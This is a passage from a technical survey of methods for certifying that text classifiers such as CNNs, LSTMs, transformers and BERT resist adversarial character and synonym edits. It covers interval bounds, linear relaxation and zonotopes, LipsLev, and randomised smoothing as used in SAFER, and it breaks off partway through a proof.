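Matching tokens by identity instead, "film" with "film", doesn't fully restore the alignment in BERT. Each input vector includes an embedding for the token's position, so "film" at position 6 has a different vector from "film" at position 5, and the same goes for every later token.

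The shift affects a convolutional network's output much less than it affects the interval bounds. The filters compute the same values for "film" wherever the word occurs, and pooling then discards its location. Only the windows that overlap the edit produce different values.

### Is IBP "inapplicable" to these models?

IBP needs continuous inputs, so earlier work applied it to word embeddings instead of the text itself. Ye and colleagues give this as their reason for calling IBP "inapplicable" to character-level and subword-level models. But characters and subwords have embeddings too. Huang and colleagues represented each character by 150 numbers and applied IBP to these vectors just as it is applied to word vectors. Later in their paper, Ye and colleagues write only that using the earlier methods on such models is "not easily achievable", which is more accurate.

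Huang and colleagues' keyboard typos never change the length of a text, so the boxes stay aligned, and IBP training could reach 73.1% robust accuracy on the SST sentences. They also trained character-level CNNs on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, with up to two typos allowed. Robust accuracy was 87.1% after IBP training, compared with 81.6% after adversarial training and 65.1% after normal training. IBP training reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 89.5% to 87.6%.

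Both robust accuracies come from exhaustive search, so they are upper limits on what IBP can certify. Huang and colleagues report that IBP's certified accuracy on AG News was close to the accuracy found by exhaustive search. For one AG News article, exhaustive search needed up to 260,282 runs of the network, while IBP needed at most 722 variants in the first layer and one set of bounds for the remaining layers.

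Whether the boxes stay aligned therefore depends on the type of edit as well as the unit of input:

| Edit | Word-level model | Character-level model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one character with another | One vector changes | One vector changes | The word may split into more or fewer tokens |
| Replace a word with a synonym | One vector changes | Later characters shift if the lengths differ | Later tokens shift if the token counts differ |
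| Delete or insert a word | Later words shift | Later characters shift | Later tokens shift |

Only some subword models cause trouble for interval bounds. The method of Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), which Ye and colleagues cite, builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for the character sequences inside it. This gives one vector per word, so a certifier could compute the vector for every synonym and put the usual box around the results. The difficulty arises with tokenisers like BERT's, which pass the pieces of a word to the network separately. Ye and colleagues' own method avoids it by substituting words in the text before the tokeniser runs.

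Ordinary boxes need a fixed text length, but that doesn't guarantee useful bounds. If an attacker may replace any character with any other, the box at every position must contain the whole alphabet. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, the boxes then cover every text of that length, and no useful classifier could pass certification. Huang and colleagues avoided this by allowing only a few keyboard typos and using a simplex for the first layer.

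Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, extended the simplex to other edits that preserve length, such as swapping two adjacent characters. They trained character-level CNNs on bounds for swaps and keyboard typos together. On AG News, robust accuracy was 86.9% with up to two swaps and two typos near the start of the article. On SST, with one swap and one typo allowed anywhere in the sentence, the bounds were too loose, which reduced clean accuracy from 77.0% under normal training to 58.8%.

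The training method A3T searches for harmful insertions and deletions instead of bounding them, then computes interval bounds for the substitutions around each text it finds. This improved robustness, but a search can miss the worst edit, so A3T does not certify its models against these edits. It also requires a network whose first layer is affine, which excludes LSTMs.

Zhang and colleagues mention that Welbl and colleagues (2020) used IBP to certify the decomposable attention model against word deletions. In its basic form, this model ignores word positions, so deleting one word does not change the input vectors of the others.

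### Keeping track of edits in an LSTM

An LSTM uses word order but has no position embeddings, and earlier words affect each step only through the state passed on from the previous step. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2021) uses this property in a method called Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC).

ARC's user describes the attacker's options as rules, each with a pattern to match, a list of replacements and a maximum number of uses. In one example, the original text is "to the movie". One rule deletes "to" or "the", and another replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". If the attacker may use each rule at most once, there are three versions of the first two words and three of the last, which makes nine possible texts of two or three words.

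ARC goes through the original text word by word. After each word, it keeps one box of possible LSTM states for each combination of edits made so far. For instance, deleting one word from "to the" leaves either "to" or "the". ARC computes the LSTM's state for each and draws a box around both states. It then processes the next word, "movie", once from that box instead of once for each text.

Let H_E(j) be the box of states after the first j original words, when the attacker has made exactly the edits E. For a rule T that replaces s words,

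H_E(j) = LSTM(xⱼ, H_E(j−1)) ⊔ LSTM(replacement, H_{E−T}(j−s)).

E−T is the list of edits E with one use of T removed, and ⊔ gives the smallest box that contains both of its arguments. The first term covers the texts in which word j is unchanged. The second covers those in which T has just been applied, and it appears only where the rule matches. If there are several rules, each adds its own such term. For a deletion, the replacement is empty, so the earlier state carries over unchanged.

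This solves the alignment problem because ARC indexes the boxes by words of the original text. The input box for "movie" contains "movie" and its permitted replacements, but never "the", even when a deletion moves "movie" from third word to second. However, ARC loses precision when it merges states. If one group of states lies between 1 and 2 and another between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12, and most of it corresponds to no text. Merging keeps the number of LSTM steps proportional to the length of the text, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rules.

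Zhang and colleagues also trained LSTMs on these bounds. They used short film reviews from SST and let the attacker apply each of two rules up to twice. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Permitted edits and training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy (exhaustive search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete common words, swap synonyms: normal training | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.9 |
| Delete common words, swap synonyms: ARC training | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
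| Duplicate words, swap synonyms: normal training | 84.6 | 0.5 | 55.1 |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms: ARC training | 80.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 |

The normally trained LSTM withstood every permitted deletion and synonym swap on 68.9% of the reviews, but ARC could certify only 4.6%. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limits to five duplications and five synonym swaps, the largest set of permitted texts grew to about 10¹⁰. ARC still certified 41.7% of the reviews with the network they had trained for two duplications and two synonym swaps.

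ARC also works for bidirectional LSTMs, which process a text in both directions, and for tree-LSTMs, which follow a sentence's grammatical structure. Its definitions allow characters as well as words, so in a character-level LSTM, changing "good" to "decent" would be a rule that replaces four characters with six. However, the published experiments use only words. A character-level network would need several times as many steps, each of which could widen the intervals.

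Recurrence also lets Xie and Alanwar certify a review preceded by any number of copies of a known passage. Their networks update each memory entry h to ah + u, where the forgetting factor a is below 1 and u is the new content. If a is 0.5 and u lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the interval for h settles between 1.8 and 2.2. Once h is inside this interval, it stays there. A certifier can extend the interval to include the states before it settles, then process the review starting from the extended interval. The method can also cover any sequence of tokens drawn from a given set, but in the experiments those bounds were informative mainly when the set held a single token.

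### Measuring edit distance inside a convolutional network

A CNN offers another way around the problem, because its pooling layer turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed size. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took every text that differs from the original by one inserted, deleted or replaced character and ran it up to the pooling layer. They then enclosed the results in a box and used IBP for the remaining layers. One AG News article had 85,686 such variants, compared with at most 722 for a single keyboard typo.

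This version of IBP is sound but has little practical value, because it runs every variant through most of the network, and running them through the rest would give the exact answer. On AG News, IBP took 31.5 seconds per text and exhaustive search took 29.1. This version also does not extend to two edits. Huang and colleagues' simplex relies on adding up separate changes to one long vector, but insertions and deletions produce vectors of different lengths, which cannot be added this way.

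Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own method, LipsLev, uses no boxes. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how much a function's output can change relative to the change in its input. Let m(P) be the margin on text P, meaning the score of the predicted category minus the score of a rival, and let d(P, Q) be the edit distance between P and another text Q. They derive a number G for which

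|m(P) − m(Q)| ≤ G · d(P, Q) for all texts P and Q.

If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits can lower the margin to 0.6 at worst, so no two edits can change the prediction. The certificate covers m(P)/G edits, rounded down, using the smallest result across all rival categories.

Finding G requires measuring distances inside the network, where a text is a sequence of vectors instead of characters. The measure used is the ERP distance, which is the smallest total size of the edits that turn one sequence into the other. The size of an insertion or deletion is the length of the vector, and the size of a replacement is the length of the difference between the two vectors. Minimising the total includes finding the best alignment, so after an insertion "film" is still compared with "film".

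Each layer can stretch this distance only by a limited factor. For the embedding layer, the factor M(E) is the length of the longest character embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. In a convolution with windows of q characters, each input vector contributes to q windows and is multiplied by a different weight matrix in each. The factor M(K) is therefore the sum of the q matrices' norms, which measure how much each can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance. The network then adds up the vectors over all positions and applies its final weights, w_y for the predicted category and w_k for the rival. For a network with l convolutional layers, this gives

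G = ‖w_y − w_k‖ · M(K₁) ⋯ M(K_l) · M(E).

The formula uses only the weights, so certifying a text takes one forward pass to compute the margin. On AG News, this took about a hundredth of a second.

After normal training, G is far too large for this to work. On SST it was 129 even under the most favourable of the three vector norms that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried, and LipsLev certified nothing. They therefore divide each layer's output by its factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This restricts the model severely, and clean accuracy on validation sentences fell from 87.2% to 66.6%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 55.7%.

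The next table shows test results, in percent, for networks with one convolutional layer. The results for each dataset use the vector norm that gave LipsLev its best result at one edit.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust to one edit (exhaustive search) | IBP, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
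| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

LipsLev is thousands of times faster than IBP at one edit, but it is often less precise. On IMDB it certified about half as many reviews as IBP, even though the networks were trained for LipsLev, not IBP. Training them for IBP would have been impractical because each text has so many variants. No other deterministic method competes with LipsLev at two edits, but its results there are low outside Fake-News. On AG News, a two-edit attack left accuracy at 46.5%, so the robust accuracy is between 13.9% and 46.5%.

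Longer texts were easier to certify. On AG News, the certified texts averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design may also contribute, since summing over more positions can produce a larger margin, while G limits the effect of one edit regardless of length.

Certificates for one or two edits cover typos, including ones that change the length, but not the synonym swap from the start of this section. Changing "good" to "decent" takes six edits (four replacements and two insertions). The bound can't take into account that the attacker may choose only from a short list of real words, so it must allow for any six edits anywhere in the text.

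LipsLev also applies only to convolutional networks. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *AdaptDel* and add that LipsLev has much lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees than their own method, which randomly deletes tokens and takes a vote. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers. First, a certifier would need a limit on how far a single edit can change the tokeniser's output. Second, leaving out the tokeniser is unattractive because transformers do poorly on some character-level tasks. Third, a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a certifier cannot compute G without changing the model or restricting the bound to texts near the original.

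*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) presents ARC-Tran, a successor to ARC for decoder-only transformers. It handles edits that change the length of the text by tracking the position encodings. In a decoder-only transformer, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so texts with the same beginning can reuse the calculation for that beginning, as they do in an LSTM. In BERT, every token's representation also depends on the tokens after it, so an edit near the end of a review changes the calculation from the first token onwards.

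## How far have certificates computed from the weights got with transformers and BERT?

Researchers have computed certificates from the weights of transformers since 2020, but only for networks much smaller than BERT. The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) quickly become too loose in a normally trained transformer. Most of this work therefore uses linear relaxation, which bounds each activation by linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers.

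### Why self-attention is hard to bound

In a self-attention layer, the network computes three vectors for each position i of the text: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. All three are affine functions of the position's current representation, so they are easy to bound. The network then computes a score for every pair of positions,

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a query. For each i, the softmax turns the scores into weights aᵢⱼ, and the layer's output at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

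One of the two difficulties that *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies is that the self-attention layer multiplies uncertain quantities together, first queries by keys and then weights by values. The attacker can change both factors of each attention score, which was not possible in the decomposable attention model that Jia and colleagues certified.

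The other difficulty is that every position depends on every other. If an attacker changes one word of a 20-word sentence, one query and one key change in the first layer, so only 39 of the 400 scores there are uncertain. But the changed word contributes to the weighted average at every position, so from the second layer on, all 400 scores are products of uncertain quantities.

IBP handles these operations with the rules for products and softmax described earlier, but because softmax exponentiates the scores, wide intervals on them give almost useless bounds. If two scores each lie between −5 and 5, IBP only bounds each attention weight between 0.00005 and 0.99995.

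### Replacing products with planes

For each activation h, linear relaxation finds two linear functions of the input x that satisfy

a · x + b ≤ h(x) ≤ a′ · x + b′

for every permitted x. These functions preserve relationships that intervals discard. For the earlier difference between two equal activations, which IBP could only place between −2 and 2, linear relaxation gets exactly 0.

Affine layers need no approximation, because a linear function of linear functions is still linear. A product needs one. Let q and k now be single entries of a query and a key, with q between q_L and q_U and k between k_L and k_U. The graph of their product is a saddle-shaped surface, and Shi and colleagues enclose it between two planes:

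k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L ≤ qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U.

The product minus the lower plane equals (q − q_L)(k − k_L), and the upper plane minus the product equals (q − q_L)(k_U − k). Every factor is at least zero, so the product lies between the two planes. Shi and colleagues also show that no other valid plane leaves a smaller total gap to the surface.

For example, let t be an input between 0 and 1, and let q = t and k = 1 − t. Both q and k lie between 0 and 1, so IBP gives their product the same range. The planes give 0 ≤ qk ≤ q. If the next layer subtracts q from the product, IBP computes a range from −1 to 1. The planes give −q ≤ qk − q ≤ 0, and since q is at most 1, the result lies between −1 and 0, which is its exact range.

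The planes are accurate only when the intervals are narrow. The largest gap between a plane and the surface is (q_U − q_L)(k_U − k_L), so doubling the width of both intervals makes the gap four times as large. This is one reason the bounds loosen so fast with depth. Each layer's gaps widen the intervals that the next layer starts from, which makes the next layer's gaps disproportionately larger.

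Shi and colleagues split the softmax into simpler steps. The exponential function curves upwards, so over any input interval, the straight line joining its values at the two ends lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The tangent must also stay above zero across the interval so that dividing by the sum of exponentials gives a finite bound. This holds if the tangent touches the curve less than 1 above the interval's lower end. Shi and colleagues bound the reciprocal of the sum in a similar way and treat the division as another product.

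A certifier can combine the bounds of successive layers in two ways. A forward pass carries linear functions of the changed words from each layer to the next. A backward pass starts from a later activation and substitutes the formulas of earlier layers until only the input remains. The backward pass gives tighter bounds, because contributions that reach an activation by different paths can cancel before the certifier replaces that activation with a line, but in self-attention it has to track every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues use the forward pass inside attention layers and the backward pass elsewhere. On small Yelp models, this certified an average radius (explained below) of 0.946 in 26 seconds. A purely backward method reached 0.947 in 140 seconds, and a purely forward one reached 0.599 in 12 seconds.

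### The first certificates for transformers

Shi and colleagues let the embedding of one word in a sentence move by up to ε in any direction, instead of using synonym sets. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the method can prove that the answer stays the same. They tested sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, trained from scratch on Yelp reviews or SST sentences. They averaged each model's results over ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words, trying every word in turn.

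They also looked for an upper limit on the radius by searching the whole vocabulary for each word's nearest replacement that changed the classifier's answer. Any valid certified radius must be smaller than the distance to that replacement. The table shows average radii in ordinary (ℓ2) distance.

| Dataset and layers | IBP | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
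| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each added layer shrinks the IBP radius by a factor of 300 to 1,400. With three layers, the radius is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.1, so the certificate covers almost no change a computer could represent.

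Linear relaxation does far better, but its results also get worse as layers are added. On Yelp, its radius falls from about half of the upper limit with one layer to 7% of it with three layers. The upper limit hardly changes, which suggests that the proofs get weaker rather than that the models become more fragile. This isn't conclusive, because the search for that limit considered only real words, and a point between words might change the model's answer at a shorter distance.

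With two words changing at once, in sentences of at most 16 words, the average radius for a three-layer Yelp model was 0.035.

The radii reflect how much the classifier relies on each word. For each of 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues used a one-layer model to find the word with the smallest certified radius relative to the length of its embedding. SST includes human sentiment ratings for single words, from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The chosen words' ratings were on average 0.57 away from the neutral rating of 2, compared with 0.47 for words chosen by their gradients. For the words with the largest radii, the average distance was 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the words that the gradient method ranked least important.

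These models also differ from standard transformers in their layer normalisation. This operation normally subtracts the mean of a position's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Shi and colleagues left out the division, which made the bounds tighter and kept clean accuracy about the same. They did not try BERT, because they considered large pre-trained models too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

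### From embedding balls to synonyms

A ball around a word's embedding is a poor match for an attacker who picks from a list of synonyms. Xu and colleagues showed how to apply linear relaxation to such lists. Their bounds end in a linear function of the word embeddings,

b + w₁ · e(x₁) + … + w_L · e(x_L),

where e(xᵢ) is the embedding of the word at position i and the vectors wᵢ come from the network. Each substitution changes only its own term, so finding the worst combination is easy. Let g(i, j) be the smallest possible value of b plus the first i terms when the attacker has replaced j of the first i words. Then g(i, j) is the smaller of

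- g(i−1, j) + wᵢ · e(xᵢ), if word i stays, and
- g(i−1, j−1) + the smallest wᵢ · e(x′) over the synonyms x′ of word i, if it changes.

For a 20-word sentence and up to six substitutions, the certifier fills in at most 140 of these values. This gives the exact minimum of the linear function over all permitted texts, without enclosing the synonyms in a box or simplex at this step. Any looseness comes from the linear function, which is only a bound on the network's output.

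Xu and colleagues tested this on SST sentences with a transformer and an LSTM, and also trained both models on the bounds. To save time during training, they used IBP for the bounds inside the network and a backward linear pass for the final bound. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show certified accuracy.

| Model, training and proof | Clean accuracy | One substitution | Six substitutions |
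|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal training, IBP proof | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer, normal training, linear proof | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
| Transformer, IBP training and proof | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer, IBP-and-linear training and proof | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| LSTM, normal training, linear proof | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM, IBP-and-linear training and proof | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

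The normally trained transformer was much easier to certify than the normally trained LSTM, despite its attention layers. The number of steps in a transformer's calculation depends only on its layers, not on the length of the text.

Training mattered more than the proof method. Training the transformer on its own bounds raised its certified accuracy for six substitutions from 38.7% to 77.4% and lowered its clean accuracy by 3.5 points. After this training, even plain IBP certified 76.6%. The tiny IBP radii in the previous table are for normally trained networks, so they don't show that IBP is always useless on transformers.

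It is less clear that this would work for BERT. Certified training would have to change the pre-trained weights enough to keep the bounds narrow through all the layers, which might destroy much of what BERT learned in pre-training.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which replaces pairs of linear bounds with zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic idea clearly for simpler networks. A zonotope describes every activation as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, t = 0.5 + 0.5u for an unknown u, so q = 0.5 + 0.5u and k = 0.5 − 0.5u. Adding q and k cancels u and gives exactly 1.

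Operations that aren't affine add new unknowns to represent the error. For instance, if z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5, so a certifier can replace it with 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25u′, where u′ is a new unknown. The 0.5z term still records how the result depends on the input.

The shared unknowns also tighten the bounds on products. In the example, qk = 0.25 − 0.25u². Since u² lies between 0 and 1, the product lies between 0 and 0.25, its true range, whereas IBP gave an upper limit of 1.

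Ordinary zonotopes let each unknown vary independently, which suits box-shaped regions better than balls. DeepT extends them to changes limited by ℓ2 or ℓ1 distance (ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates). Its certified radii were on average 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method.

DeepT also produced the first certificates for transformers on long texts in which the attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on texts for which checking every variant would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as DeepT does. That ratio also means those texts had far fewer variants than a typical IMDB review.

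### Tighter bounds on the softmax

Later papers improved individual steps of the calculation. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced the linear bounds on the softmax used by Shi and colleagues and in DeepT with curved ones, which they proved are always at least as tight. The curves still enclose a convex region, so standard optimisation software can work with them. Wei and colleagues also note that DeepT, unlike the method of Shi and colleagues, uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1.

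*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) went further and solved one part of the problem exactly. Given an interval for each attention score, a certifier needs the smallest possible attention-weighted average of fixed numbers cⱼ, one for each position. Each cⱼ measures how much attention to that position helps the correct answer.

Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average in only one direction, so the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its interval. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K positions. The average is smallest when the positions with the lowest cⱼ have high scores and the rest have low scores, so after sorting the positions by cⱼ, the certifier only has to try the K + 1 possible places to switch from high to low.

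For example, if two positions have scores between 0 and 1, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, IBP gives each attention weight a lower limit of 0.27. Its lower limit for the average is then 0.27 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 0.81, even though an average of 1 and 2 can't be below 1. The exact method sets the first score to 1 and the second to 0, and gets 1.27.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this on small image classifiers with a single attention layer. For a model that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, their method certified 77.8% of the correctly classified images against pixel changes of up to 0.03, compared with 20.3% for a standard linear-relaxation method. The gain was smaller for a network that classified pictures of clothing and had a further nonlinear part after the attention layer. Its certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at a pixel change of 0.02.

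They also proved that no method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals and the numbers cⱼ alone. A tighter bound has to use information that the intervals leave out, such as that two scores always rise together, or that a change which raises a score also changes the value it multiplies.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero, makes it possible to verify a whole transformer exactly. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used this change to write the search for the maximum robustness as an optimisation problem with integer variables and quadratic constraints, and solved it exactly. They applied the method to a lane departure warning system for cars, not to text. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, note that this approach scales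 less well than approximate bounds.

### Blending two planes

Liu and colleagues returned to the product of queries and keys. The upper plane of Shi and colleagues touches the surface along two edges of the permitted rectangle. There is a second valid plane that touches it along the other two edges:

qk ≤ k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L.

The two planes leave the same total space above the surface, but they are tighter in different places. Taking the lower plane at each point would give the best bound, but that bound is not linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially as the bounds pass through the network.

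Their method, BuFFeT, uses a weighted average of the two planes instead:

(1 − α) × first plane + α × second plane, with α between 0 and 1.

The average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, so any α in this range gives a valid one. Lower planes work the same way. With α = 0, BuFFeT uses the same planes as Shi and colleagues.

In the earlier example, where q = t and k = 1 − t, the first upper plane is q and the second is k. Each can be as large as 1, so neither alone improves on IBP's upper limit for the product. Blending them with α = 0.5 gives (q + k)/2, which is always 0.5. This is half of IBP's limit, but still twice the true maximum of 0.25.

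Blending also let Liu and colleagues apply to transformers two established methods from older work on simpler networks. The lower of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), and replacing ReLU(x) with the line αx gives exactly the blend above, so both methods for choosing the line's slope can also choose α. The simpler version of BuFFeT sets each α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less space. The stronger version adjusts every α by gradient descent to raise the lower limit on the margin between the predicted category and its closest rival. It stops once this limit is above zero, which certifies the answer.

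They compared both versions with the method of Shi and colleagues on ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on SST and five on Yelp. For each dataset, four were ordinary transformers with one, two, three or six layers. The fifth was TinyBERT, a compact model trained to imitate BERT, with four layers and ReLU activations. Each classifier had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. In each task, one word's embedding could move within an ℓ1 ball.

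With one layer, all three methods performed about equally, but the differences grew with depth. For six-layer models, the simple rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the earlier method's, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was a factor of about 2.7. The simple rule sometimes did worse than the earlier method, while the optimised version did worse only once.

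Even the largest gain does not make up for the losses from adding layers. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on Yelp, the average ℓ1 radius fell by a factor of more than six, from 1.81 with one layer to 0.28 with three.

Optimisation is also slow. On six-layer SST models, finding the largest certified radius for one word of one sentence took an average of 11 seconds with the earlier method, 13 seconds with the simple rule and 974 seconds (about 16 minutes) with the optimised version, on two high-end graphics processors. For TinyBERT on SST, the optimised version took just under five minutes. It spends this time repeating the same calculation, so a user can stop it early. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the optimised version took about 800 steps to certify a radius that the earlier method could not.

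### What still separates these results from BERT

BuFFeT's experiments certify predictions within a ball around a word's embedding, which is a narrower guarantee than certified accuracy against synonyms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ball may contain few meaningful words, so the certificate may have limited practical use for text. A small ball may contain no other word. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their planes with methods that draw a box around the embeddings of meaningful replacements, much as Jia and colleagues did. That box could be much larger than the balls certified in BuFFeT's experiments, which would make the planes looser.

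BERT's subword tokens add to this problem. If a one-token word has a three-token synonym, no ball around the word's embedding, however large, contains the text with the synonym. A certificate against synonyms for BERT would need tight bounds on attention and a way to handle the shift in later tokens' positions. ARC-Tran tracks such shifts, but only for decoder-only transformers.

BERT's layer normalisation and activation function also make it harder to certify. Like Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues left the division out of layer normalisation in their ordinary transformers. BERT includes it, so a certifier would have to bound a square, a square root and another division at every position, twice in each layer. BERT also replaces ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function. Both operations can be bounded, and Shi and colleagues derived the linear bounds needed for the full normalisation,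 but each operation makes the overall bounds looser.

Size is another obstacle. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, twice as many as the deepest model in the BuFFeT experiments, and accepts texts of up to 512 tokens. At that length, self-attention computes 262,144 scores per head in every layer, compared with 1,024 for the 32-word sentences on which Shi and colleagues tested their method. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage.

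Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that researchers have mostly turned to other kinds of guarantee for large language models. Some certify a procedure wrapped around the model, much as Ye and colleagues certify a majority vote, and others give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts. Neither kind gives a worst-case bound on the network's internal computation.

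## How can output queries alone prove robustness?

Randomised smoothing can prove robustness from output queries alone. The original, or base, classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a text, and the smoothed classifier returns the label that gets the most votes. When an attacker changes a few words, most of the altered copies that were possible before remain possible, so the vote changes only a little, whatever the base classifier is.

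### From noisy images to altered texts

The technique comes from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and take a vote over the noisy copies. Suppose there are two categories and the winner gets a share p of the votes. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer on every image within a distance of

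σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, a 90% share certifies a distance of 0.64 and a 99% share certifies 1.16.

The proof finds the base classifier whose share drops most when the attacker shifts the image, out of all those that would give the observed share p. This worst-case classifier separates the two categories with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share stays above one half within the stated distance, so no other base classifier with share p can lose the vote there. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a weaker guarantee for the same kind of vote. Cohen and colleagues showed that their own guarantee is the largest possible when the certifier knows only the vote shares.

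The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a smoothed 50-layer network was correct and certified for changes of up to 0.5 on 49% of test images. No other certified defence was known to work on ImageNet at the time.

Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, because there is no text halfway between "film" and "movie". In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) developed a version for discrete inputs, in which each entry keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise changes to another possible value chosen uniformly at random. They tested it on images and molecules, but note that it also covers fixed-length sequences of tokens.

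Replacing words in a text with arbitrary others soon destroys its meaning, so a useful vote on text needs replacements that mostly preserve the meaning. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports the effect of random replacements on a classifier that takes both images and text. When the replacements could fall anywhere in the text, the smoothed classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 76% at a replacement rate of 10%, to 32% at 25% and to 4% at 50%.

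### SAFER's random replacements

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, replaces each word x with a word drawn at random from a perturbation set P(x). This set contains x itself and, by default, up to 99 other words with similar uses. The attacker chooses replacements from a different set, the synonym set S(x).

To make an altered copy Z of a text X, SAFER replaces every word xᵢ with a random word from P(xᵢ). It draws each word independently, and all the words in a perturbation set are equally likely. The vote share of a category c is

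g(X, c) = the probability that f(Z) = c,

where f is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the category with the largest share.

A two-word text shows how this leads to a proof. Let the text be "good film", and let the attacker be able to change "good" to "great" and "film" to "movie". The perturbation sets are:

| Word | Perturbation set |
|---|---|
| good | good, great, fine, nice |
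| great | good, great, fine, superb |
| film | film, movie, picture, feature |
| movie | film, movie, picture, flick |

"Good film" and "great movie" each have 4 × 4 = 16 possible altered copies. The two sets share nine phrases, because "good" and "great" have three replacements in common, and so do "film" and "movie". If the base classifier labels all 16 copies of "good film" as positive, nine copies of "great movie" must also be positive. Even if the classifier labels the other seven, such as "superb flick", as negative, the positive label wins by nine votes to seven.

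So the certifier has proved something about "great movie" without querying any phrase that only "great movie" can produce. With a third word of the same kind, the two texts would share only 27 of 64 copies, and the proof would fail because the other 37 could outvote the shared ones.

### Proving the bound

In general, the proof depends on the overlap of each word. This is the smallest share of a word's perturbation set that is also in the perturbation set of one of its synonyms:

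q_x = min |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|, over all x′ in S(x).

In the example, every overlap is 0.75. The theorem requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of the same size. If the attacker may change at most R words, the certifier takes the R smallest overlaps in the text and computes

q_X = 1 − (the product of the R smallest overlaps).

Ye and colleagues prove that no permitted substitution can change any category's vote share by more than this:

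|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X for every X′ in B(X) and every category c.

They derive the bound by optimising over all functions that could have produced the observed vote share, but one can also prove it by counting:

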